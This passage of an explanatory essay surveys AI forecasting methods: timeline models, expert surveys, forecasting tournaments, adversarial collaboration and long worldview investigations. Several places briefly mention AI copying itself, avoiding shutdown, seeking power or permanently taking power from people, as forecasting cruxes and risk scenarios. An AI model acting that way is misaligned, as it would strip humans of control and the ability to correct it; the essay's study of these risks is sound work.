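Despite the agreement, the forecasts changed substantially three months later. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029. Lifland and colleagues then moved their forecast to 2027 because METR's estimate for Anthropic provided a measurement of a speed-up that they had previously inferred largely from staff surveys and personal judgement. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change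 the main conclusions.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median or most likely date | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 | Slow algorithmic progress |
| AI 2027 model, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 | The shape of the growth curve and the speed-up from AI |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Superhuman coder | Late 2031 | Diminishing returns and a smaller speed-up |
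| Update of April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster growth of time horizons |
| Update of November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | METR's estimate for Anthropic |

The milestones differ, and none had arrived when the forecasters made these estimates, so nobody can yet say which date was best. If AI does replace coders in 2027, the old model, with its bug and odd curve, will have come closer than its much more careful replacement, but that would not justify the curve. The old model overstated the speed-up from AI at the beginning of 2025, and the new one seems to have understated how quickly the speed-up would grow. Readers who judge models only by their dates would favor the wrong one. Published inputs are more useful than published medians because readers can use them to check whether a forecast was right because its parts were right.

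### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

Some critics object to the whole practice because a probability model covers only the possibilities that somebody has listed, and for questions about the distant future the most important one may be missing. Philosophers and economists call this unawareness. A careful forecaster in 1930 who estimated the chance that a war would destroy civilisation would have left out nuclear weapons, because Szilard had not yet thought of the chain reaction. Better data on armies would not have helped, and a figure such as 3% would have looked much more precise than the forecaster's knowledge justified.

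The usual remedy is to reserve some probability for "something else", as Cotra did with the 10% for inadequate anchors. But nobody can measure how much to reserve, and it is even harder to say how a policy would perform in cases nobody has described. Modellers often assume that unknown effects cancel out, which is itself a claim about the unknown. Some philosophers prefer a range of probabilities to a single one. A range is more honest, but a policy may look good at one end of it and bad at the other.

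The reply is that people have to act anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI risk with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which engineers warned against, also without large statistical trials to rely on. The probabilities that risk managers use are often imprecise and disputed, but there is no alternative to them, because doing nothing is also a choice. Carlsmith similarly thinks we can do better than "brute agnosticism", since anyone who tries to influence the future is in effect betting on it, with or without stated odds. Unforeseen developments can also make a danger more pressing. The biological anchors forecast made AI look further away than it was, and people who dismissed it as too uncertain to worry about misjudged the direction of the error.

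This reply justifies only rough numbers, and how much they help depends on the decision. A precaution that would be worth taking at a 1% risk of catastrophe is also worth taking at 40%, so it is worth taking across Carlsmith's whole range. If the choice would change at 5%, the calculation cannot settle it. Estimating the size of the risk also helps little when the doubt is about whether a precaution would reduce it. For example, Flynn's joint AI project would be worth more the greater the danger from races, but if it leaked, it might do the most harm when that danger was greatest.

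## What does expert elicitation add when nobody is an expert?

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland put their numbers into the same model and got dates two years apart for the arrival of the automated coder. A reader with no opinion about those inputs may want to know what a few hundred other informed people would have entered. Expert elicitation collects such judgements in a structured way, usually as probabilities or dates. Safety engineers and volcanologists have used it for decades when data are scarce but people have relevant experience. Nobody has experience of a transition to superhuman AI, so researchers question people who know about related subjects, such as machine learning, economics or forecasting.

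### Ways of asking

In a one-off survey, many people answer the same questions once. It is cheap, it can reach thousands, and respondents cannot influence one another. But they don't have to explain their answers, and some will spend less than a minute on a question about the next fifty years.

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets people react to one another without meeting. Each panellist answers privately and gives reasons. An organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary, typically the median, the range of the middle half of the answers and the arguments for unusual ones, and invites them to revise. This continues for several rounds, until the answers settle. Anonymity keeps the most senior person from dominating and makes it easier for panellists to change their answers. In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven specialists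 how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but the highest final answer was only roughly twice the lowest. Panellists may converge because they learn from one another, but they can also drift towards the median because they are tired of defending an outlying answer, and the method provides no way to tell which has happened.

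Roger Cooke's "classical model", published in 1991, tests experts before using their answers. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every unknown quantity and for "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers only the analyst knows. Out of 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. Suppose Ann's counts are 1, 8, 10 and 1, and Bob's are 3, 7, 6 and 4. Seven true values fell outside Bob's 5th to 95th percentile ranges, though he thought each range was 90% likely to contain the answer. A statistical test gives the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, which is 97% for Ann and under 3% for Bob.

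The analyst weights each expert by multiplying this calibration score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that nobody gains influence by giving uselessly wide ones. If Ann's and Bob's ranges are equally narrow, Ann counts nearly 40 times as much as Bob, and many analysts would drop Bob altogether. The method depends on seed questions that resemble the real ones. A volcanologist can answer seed questions about past eruptions, but for AI the nearest equivalent is questions about next year's benchmark scores, and someone who predicts those well may have no special insight into 2100.

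In forecasting tournaments, participants answer many questions over months, and organisers pay them for accuracy. Philip Tetlock's tournaments on world politics identified "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. If organisers reward only accuracy, a participant with a good argument has a reason to keep it secret. In a persuasion tournament, they therefore also pay for written reasons that improve other people's forecasts. When the outcome is decades away, organisers can pay participants for predicting one another's answers, because those predictions can be checked immediately.

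### Scoring and pooling the answers

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

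Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% can expect 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by saying 70%, while saying either 90% or 50% worsens the expected score to 0.25. But this incentive almost disappears for rare disasters. If no disaster happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% scores even less, so a hundredfold disagreement hardly affects anyone's prize. If the disaster is human extinction and it does happen, no prize can be awarded.

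The organiser must then combine the answers, and the choice of method can affect the headline figure as much as the answers themselves do. Suppose five people put a risk at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The median is 2% and the mean is about 10.6%. Some forecasters prefer to average the odds on a log scale, which gives about 2.7%.

The average of a set of forecasts always has a Brier score at least as good as the forecasters' average score. For example, if two people forecast 40% and 80% and the event happens, they score 0.36 and 0.04 (lower is better), which averages 0.20, while their mean forecast of 60% scores 0.16. The mean can still score worse than the best forecaster, and averaging helps little when everyone makes the same mistake.

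### What 2,778 AI researchers said in 2023

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues the year before. They offered everyone $50 after a trial showed that this clearly raised the response rate, and 2,778 people replied, 15% of those with working addresses. The invitations described the subject vaguely so that people with strong opinions about AI would not be more likely to take part, and checks found no large bias in who replied.

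To keep the survey short, the software gave each person a random selection of questions. When asked for dates, respondents gave three years, each paired with a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average includes sceptics, so if 40% of respondents thought that something would never happen, the other 60% would need an average probability of 83% for the pooled figure to reach 50%.

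The survey asked about full human-level performance in two ways. One group estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the pooled forecast reached 50% in 2047. Another group estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the forecast reached 50% in 2116. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The second date was 69 years after the first, but it should have been no later, because an occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

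The first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), found a similar gap. Its 352 respondents put the automation of all labour 122 years away, decades after human-level performance on all tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some respondents may have pictured physical work for one question but not the other, or ignored the instruction about feasibility.

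The form of the answer also mattered. People who gave a year for each of three probabilities put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of three years put it 34 years away. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) describes a separate study in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million when it asked for odds of one in some number and gave examples such as being struck by lightning. Specialists who have already settled on a number probably vary less with the format, but the study didn't test them.

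These gaps are a good reason not to quote 2047 as what experts believe. They are also useful in disentanglement, because they show with little effort where a concept is unclear. If two definitions that ought to mean the same thing get answers 69 years apart, respondents are picturing different events, and researchers should find out what each group has in mind before asking for more dates.

Later surveys have not produced a consensus, and the choice of whom to ask may affect the answer more than anything that happens between one survey and the next. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that in December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The 2023 respondents had said 27 years, or about 2050. OpenAI published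 a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, so a year of extra evidence had moved the forecast slightly in the wrong direction. People who follow forecasting closely expected much faster progress. In a survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. Their 2025 predictions were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported that foreign policy experts disagreed about almost everything except that governments were failing to keep up.

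### Four months of paid argument

If disagreements came mainly from hasty answers, giving people more time and a reason to argue should reduce them. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 superforecasters and specialists went through four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for reasoning that helped others. They made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at other teams' reasoning.

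The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that the estimates reflected general outlook as well as knowledge of each subject. Few participants, even the most active, changed their minds.

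In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that people strongly worried about AI gave especially extreme answers about the distant future but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues think this is easier to explain if participants were looking for support for what they already believed than if they were patiently weighing evidence, and that participants did so more freely when a wrong answer would not embarrass them for decades.

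People who were good at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weaker evidence for the low estimates than it appears, because if most participants give low estimates, someone who thinks as they do will find them easier to predict, whether or not those estimates are right.

The tournament may also have been a poor setting for persuasion. In comments on the announcement, participants described slow written exchanges with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One spent around 90 minutes on a first forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another wanted to set up calls. More than half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the divide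 between the groups was partly one between communities. The groups did not come to agree in this format, and the tournament does not show whether they would in a better one.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

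| Achievement | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the last row is scored as a yes-or-no question, both groups were badly wrong. The superforecasters did worse, with a Brier score of about 0.95 compared with about 0.84 for the other group, where 1 is the worst possible score.

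Specialists were less accurate than superforecasters on the climate questions. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Specialists were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. In both AI and climate, they expected more technological change than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their results on AI are therefore not clear evidence that specialists deserve more trust. They may have known more about AI, or they may only have expected their own subject to move quickly.

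Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favours such rules. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not beat extending the current trend either.

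The institute also found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their opinions about extinction. Cooke's method uses people's performance on questions with known answers to decide whom to trust on questions without them, but here that performance gave no guidance. Anyone who wants to dismiss the worried specialists or the calm superforecasters therefore has to examine their arguments.

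### Looking for cruxes on purpose

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive design, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree study their disagreement together. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eleven "concerned" specialists and eleven "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, wrote and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

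During the discussion, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion did not cause all of this small movement. Of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk received after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

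The participants' main task was to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. A crux matters more if it is likely to change somebody's estimate and if the change would be large. Suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring discovery that would lower it to 6.2%. Without the discovery, the estimate would rise to 29.7%, because the possible later estimates have to average out to the present one: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. A sceptic who starts at 1% might see a 20% chance of an alarming discovery that would raise the estimate to 3.37%. Without that discovery, the estimate would fall to 0.41%. At least half of each group had questions about as informative as these.

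One of the best cruxes for both sides was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow a typical gap between the two sides by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Other promising questions were informative for only one side. The concerned group would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or an AI visibly seeking power. Neither group would learn much from near-term economic effects, which people often argue about.

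The concerned group and the sceptics mostly disagreed about when AI would become dangerous, even though their estimates of the danger appeared to differ by a factor of 200. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping events by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, to a broader set of very bad outcomes occurring within the next thousand years.

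The dates reflected two starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group began from the extinction of many large animals on most continents after humans arrived. An observation before 2030 could not easily overturn either starting point. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) later presented the study as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration. That description is fair, but the study did succeed in locating the disagreement.

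The definition of catastrophe was narrower than many readers would expect. An outcome counted only if humanity died out or if, for at least a million years, its population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI permanently took all power from eight billion living people would not count, although Carlsmith's argument is about that outcome. One reader of the results thought extinction was about five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome, and found the focus on extinction misleading. Some of the sceptics' low figures may reflect the definition.

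### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the institute's current project, which surveys computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Asking the same people repeatedly shows whether they change their minds, which separate surveys cannot do.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. One question used Nate Silver's scale of technological impact, on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average expert's expected level for AI in 2040 had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this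 happens, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Some forecasts were out of date almost immediately. Experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd, who is on the panel, found that superforecasters had expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in the 2025 answers, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance to AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave at most 30%. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave only a 5% chance of this happening that year. OpenAI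 published a solution to one of the problems in September.

Some forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, but most forecasters correctly expected little effect on output and employment by now. Todd blames the errors in his own early forecasts on assuming that progress would settle between its older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. If many others assumed the same, their errors were not independent, and averaging their forecasts would not have helped much.

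Bouchard found a different kind of error in the panel's first report. Panellists had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and had estimated what percentage of the panel would later choose each one as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute at first wrongly presented this predicted share of votes as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A panellist who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as one who thinks 30% is only the most likely share. The institute corrected the wording in December 2025, after further pressure from titotal.

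Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was ambitious enough to push answers upwards. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but "rarely" found new solutions to hard problems. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that some panellists thought this scenario had already arrived. Later progress has favoured Murphy's side, at least in mathematics, where Todd counts hundreds of open problems that AI had solved by October 2026. But panellists who disagree about what AI can do today will have trouble agreeing about what it will do in 2030, and their answers mix the two disagreements.

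### What the answers are good for

Asking people works best as a way to measure disagreement. In eight weeks, the adversarial collaboration ruled out the idea that sceptics doubted whether powerful AI would arrive this century. Without it, an observer could have assumed they did and spent years collecting evidence on the question. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far they disagreed with a typical colleague about the date of human-level AI. Some 44% said "not much", although the dates respondents gave spanned many decades, so many of them evidently did not know how unusual their own opinions were.

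No method of pooling can supply knowledge that none of the respondents has. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. One face has a star, two have none, and nobody has seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star is therefore between one in six and four in six. Asking a thousand people for a single probability might produce a very stable median, but we would learn nothing about the three hidden faces. CSET recommends reporting both ends of the range, which at least shows a decision-maker how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

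Strategists also need to know what would happen if somebody acted, and it is hard to put that question to a panel. Suppose a panel estimated the risk of catastrophe if governments set up Flynn's joint AI project and if they did not. Governments would be more likely to set it up if AI already looked dangerous, so the panel could correctly report a higher risk in worlds with the project even if the project reduced the risk. Alexander explains the same problem using elections and the economy. One remedy is to specify more circumstances in each question, but every extra circumstance multiplies the number of questions. Someone also has to decide what would count as a joint project, and who could join it, before a panel can say anything useful. Carlsmith had already defined the terms of the argument about power-seeking AI, which is why superforecasters could later rate its premises.

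Defenders of elicitation argue that the alternative is usually worse. Somebody has to supply the numbers in a strategic argument, and a pooled forecast depends less on one author's mood, friends and favorite theory. The arithmetic of the Brier score supports this, as does the persuasion tournament, where the pooled forecast did better than a typical participant. Single authors also differ greatly from panels, sometimes in unexpected directions. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about a thirtieth of the risk from engineered pandemics. The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times more likely than engineered pathogens to cause extinction by 2100. Extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

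The reply is right about an author picked at random, but less convincing about one who has studied the question for years and published the reasoning. The panel's median for AGI was 2050, while Lifland and colleagues think AI may well match top experts at nearly everything by the end of 2027. The panel answered before METR's estimate for Anthropic appeared and defined AGI differently, but neither explains a gap of more than twenty years. Panels have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, and Todd rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. But that comparison relies on a scenario picked after it had succeeded, and in 2025 few readers could have known which of many confident authors to believe. The panel's median, adjusted for its record of underestimating AI, is still a sensible place to start for readers who cannot judge the arguments. Those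 who can should look at why the small team and the panel differ, because the pooled number leaves out the reasons.

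## How are long investigations carried out, and how can anyone tell whether they are right?

Readers who want the reasons behind a forecast need work by someone who has spent months or years on one question. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had to decide which AI projects to fund, paid its staff to write long reports of this kind, which it called worldview investigations. They include Cotra's report on biological anchors and Carlsmith's on power-seeking AI.

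Luke Muehlhauser thought that a lack of strategic clarity was the main obstacle to efforts to reduce risk from AI. Even people with the same aims disagreed about when powerful AI would arrive, how fast takeoff would be, how hard alignment would be and what success would look like. *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* (Muehlhauser 2022) defines a worldview investigation as one that gives a tentative best-guess answer, usually in numbers, to one of these large questions, or examines a consideration that should noticeably change the answer.

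Muehlhauser's main advice is to tackle the question directly and reach a number, even one the author cannot fully justify and will revise later. Carlsmith had already worked this way in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), one of Muehlhauser's examples. Carlsmith called the views in the report "rough, unstable" and more than doubled the estimate a year later. Muehlhauser also tells authors to show people rough drafts early and to abandon any detour that could not change the approximate answer.

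### How long does a report need to be?

Open Philanthropy's five main reports on when transformative AI will arrive total about 355,000 words, or 1,185 pages. Muehlhauser's 2017 report on which animals are conscious is about 485 pages, and it helped Open Philanthropy decide to fund work on fish welfare. Carlsmith's report is about 90 pages.

Muehlhauser claimed that one-off papers and posts of under 100 pages typically add little to strategic understanding, though they may help with narrower tactical questions. Even a good one is not thorough enough to persuade people or solid enough for later work to build on. Muehlhauser had learned more from projects that often took one to five person-years, such as Saif Khan's papers on the supply chain for computer chips. After five papers, Muehlhauser still could not tell whether Khan was making strategic progress. By about the eighth, two years in,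 Khan had investigated most of the key premises and objections, and the series made a fairly robust case for a particular set of policies.

A commenter found the claim about short papers odd. Research has always advanced through narrow papers that a community later combines, and many of Khan's own early papers were short. Khan published them separately, so others could criticise each one before the long report existed. An author who works this way gets more feedback and can wait to write a long report until it is clear which ideas survive.

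Muehlhauser agreed that progress can be incremental, but replied that this almost never works when different authors build on one another's "minimum viable papers". A single author or team keeps context and tacit knowledge from the earlier papers that an outsider would lack.

Later work on AI timelines partly supports the commenter. METR published measurements, the AI Futures Project put them into a model, titotal found faults in the model, and Cotra worked out what METR's figure for Anthropic implied about the speed of researchers. No single team did all of this, and much of it appeared in blog posts. But these contributors followed one another's work closely, so they shared much of the context that Muehlhauser thinks outsiders lack. They also had a measured quantity to work with, and there is none for a question such as how hard alignment will be.

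Length also makes a report harder to check. At 250 words a minute, the five timelines reports take about 24 hours to read, while Carlsmith's takes less than two hours. Carlsmith's report is slightly under Muehlhauser's 100-page limit, and its brevity probably made it easier to find its many later reviewers.

### A procedure for investigating a large question

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later worked at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, in *Learning By Writing* (2022), recommends organising an investigation around writing instead of reading:

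1. Choose a claim that would be important if true and that is not obviously wrong.
2. Read the one to three most prominent pieces on each side, and talk to a few people who know more.
3. Write down an answer immediately and defend it boldly, even though it is premature.
4. List the weaknesses in the argument.
5. Pick the question most likely to change the answer, and read only what helps with that.
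6. Revise the answer, or switch sides and argue for the opposite.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until it becomes hard to find new problems.
8. Show the draft to friends, then to experts and the public, and use their objections to continue.

Karnofsky's example is the claim that human life has gradually and consistently improved. The first draft defended this claim and inferred that hunter-gatherers must have had bad lives because they came at the start of the trend. Its obvious weaknesses were that the charts all came from books that argued for progress, and that violence was only one aspect of hunter-gatherers' lives. Karnofsky then wrote the opposite, that hunter-gatherers had good mental health and fair relations between the sexes until farming ruined both. After several more rounds, Karnofsky rejected both drafts and concluded that early violence was high and probably got worse after farming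 began, before it eventually declined.

The argument for writing early is that a large question contains too many smaller ones to study them all before drafting. For example, "Has life got better?" can be asked about each measure of welfare in each period. Once he had a draft, Karnofsky could see that learning about hunter-gatherers would matter more than checking another chart of the past few centuries.

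An early answer may also bias the reading that follows, and switching sides is meant to counteract this. The evidence that it does is mostly Karnofsky's own experience. A reader of *Learning By Writing* reported that Karnofsky's posts on research had been directly useful at work, but this does not show that the method makes conclusions more accurate.

**Going back to the evidence.** Step 5 sometimes means suspending trust in other people's judgement and digging into a question as deeply as possible, as Karnofsky describes in *Minimal-trust investigations* (2021). GiveWell did this for insecticide-treated bednets. A respected review of randomised trials had found that nets save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children they protect. Karnofsky read the trials and found that researchers had taken great trouble to make sure people used their nets, sometimes visiting daily or weekly, which charities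 do not do. The latest trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now distribute.

GiveWell therefore needed separate evidence on whether people still used the nets and whether mosquitoes had become resistant. Some of the evidence was circular, such as a set of malaria "data" made up of estimates that assumed malaria would be lower wherever charities had distributed more nets. The case for nets held up, though with more doubts, and Karnofsky says most such investigations end with much more doubt than this one.

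Nobody can check more than a few beliefs this way, so Karnofsky also uses these investigations to decide whom to trust. He studies a small part of a subject in depth, sees who reasons well about it, and trusts those people on the rest. Titotal's examination of the code behind *AI 2027* would serve this purpose. A reader who followed the argument about the growth curve could see how each side handled a precise criticism and weigh their other claims accordingly. Karnofsky warns that an outsider may misunderstand the part they studied, and he looks for people who are thoughtful and responsive about it, whether or not they agree.

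In *The Wicked Problem Experience* (2022), Karnofsky describes from memory how he looked for a claim worth defending when he tried to explain GiveWell's first recommendations in 2007. One draft said that GiveWell had looked for the single charity that saved the most lives per dollar. This was too strong, because GiveWell's own page on its top choice said that the evidence did not conclusively demonstrate an impact. The next draft said that GiveWell had emailed 107 organisations, heard from 59 and made a largely arbitrary choice among the finalists, which gave donors no reason to care. A third said that the top charities were those with verifiable evidence of impact, ranked by estimated cost-effectiveness.

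To defend the third version, Karnofsky started checking the websites of the 48 charities that had not replied. The first six took an hour, so the whole list should have taken eight hours. After two weeks, Karnofsky had read many papers about wells and iron supplements but had finished only a third of the list. Much of this work was unnecessary, because rewording the claim would have avoided the problem. Karnofsky called the final product "pretty bad", and a few years later GiveWell's top charities were completely different.

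Karnofsky, in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* (2022), recommends several habits for avoiding such detours:

- Work from a complete outline, and go back to it as soon as part of the argument fails.
- Predict the finishing date from the pace so far, because someone who studies the first three sub-questions very thoroughly may be on course to take years.
- Instead of leaving a gap marked "to do", write the shortest version of the point that reflects what you currently believe.
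- When a question would take another 100 hours, consider writing down a best guess and adding the question to a published list for further investigation.

These shortcuts leave open how rigorous the result needs to be. Karnofsky measures rigor by how many hours a critic would need to show that the conclusion is significantly wrong or much less robust than the author claimed. The critic could be a clever outsider, an accessible specialist or the best-placed person in the world. GiveWell became much better at keeping donors when a clever outsider would have needed about 10 hours to do this. In 2022, Karnofsky guessed that even the best-placed critic would need more than 100.

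The test penalises overconfidence, but claims about the distant future can pass it too easily. A critic may fail to refute a forecast for 2070 because nobody has evidence either way. The forecast can then pass simply because its author admitted to being unsure, even if it is wrong.

It is also hard to say how much the extra effort improves the answer. One reader suggested, without really endorsing the idea, that choosing good charities is easier than Karnofsky makes it sound. Giving What We Can had recommended the same bednet charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, after a much faster process. If a quick method and a slow one agree, the slow one may still justify more confidence, but researchers should try the quick one first.

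### Reasoning transparency

A long report is hard to use if readers cannot tell which claims matter or how the author reached them. Muehlhauser's *Reasoning Transparency* (2017) therefore recommends opening with a summary that links to the supporting sections, saying which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and stating how confident the author is in each major claim and why.

The stated reason might be a careful reading of the studies, a quick look at them, expert opinion that the author cannot assess, or just intuition. Muehlhauser once wrote "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" about a finding on sleep monitors, wording that is rare in journal articles. Precision is better where the claim matters. In a report on insomnia treatments, Muehlhauser claimed to have found a fairly complete list of about 70 systematic reviews. A footnote explained that "fairly complete" meant 70% confidence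 that the list was missing fewer than five reviews that met certain conditions. Another researcher could check that by searching for missing reviews.

The same advice covers facts that might embarrass the author. In his report on consciousness, Muehlhauser discloses that he held its four main assumptions before starting and became more convinced of them along the way, possibly through confirmation bias. He also explains that his probabilities for each species came from intuition, and that he made the report's table comparing animals on several factors afterwards, to try to identify what had influenced them. Without that explanation, readers would probably assume that the probabilities came from the table.

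Transparency takes time. GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation has 125 endnotes, and Muehlhauser thinks most analysts should not go that far. Transparency makes a report easier to check, but not more accurate. When an author says that a crucial number is a guess, critics know to focus on it, but they still have nothing to compare it with.

### Does success in research show good strategic judgement?

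Readers who cannot check a number often look at who produced it. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that this leads people to defer too much to successful researchers, including Nanda. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how neural networks compute their answers. After Nanda's talks on the subject, people would ask whether the work would matter if some companies ignored safety, and they took the replies more seriously than Nanda thought they should.

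The argument is mainly that strategists get less feedback than technical researchers. An interpretability researcher can run experiments that expose a wrong idea, but a strategist extrapolates from old trends and rough analogies and may never get enough evidence to notice a mistake. Some people who do excellent work when they are constantly corrected may therefore form bad opinions about strategy and keep them. Strategy also requires knowledge that technical researchers do not need for their jobs, such as how governments are likely to react or which companies can afford to compete.

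Nanda considers a good research record some evidence of strategic judgement, but far from enough. Groundbreaking research is better evidence, especially if someone has done it more than once. But it mostly shows that they can pursue ambitious goals, which is different from knowing which goals will matter.

A commenter who works on AI policy agreed but thought it depends on the type of research. Interpretability may be particularly poor training because its feedback is so good, while political science and research on the social effects of AI give people practice at reasoning without good feedback. Another commenter pointed out that prominent researchers get confidential information and time with important people, which generally improves their opinions even if they started with no special talent. Their prominence also attracts people who want to persuade them of something.

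Nanda recommends learning many people's views well enough to argue for them, then forming an overall picture. But as Nanda also says, people's opinions often reflect those of the people they talk to most. Ten researchers who often talk to each other may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

### Other ways to judge a strategist

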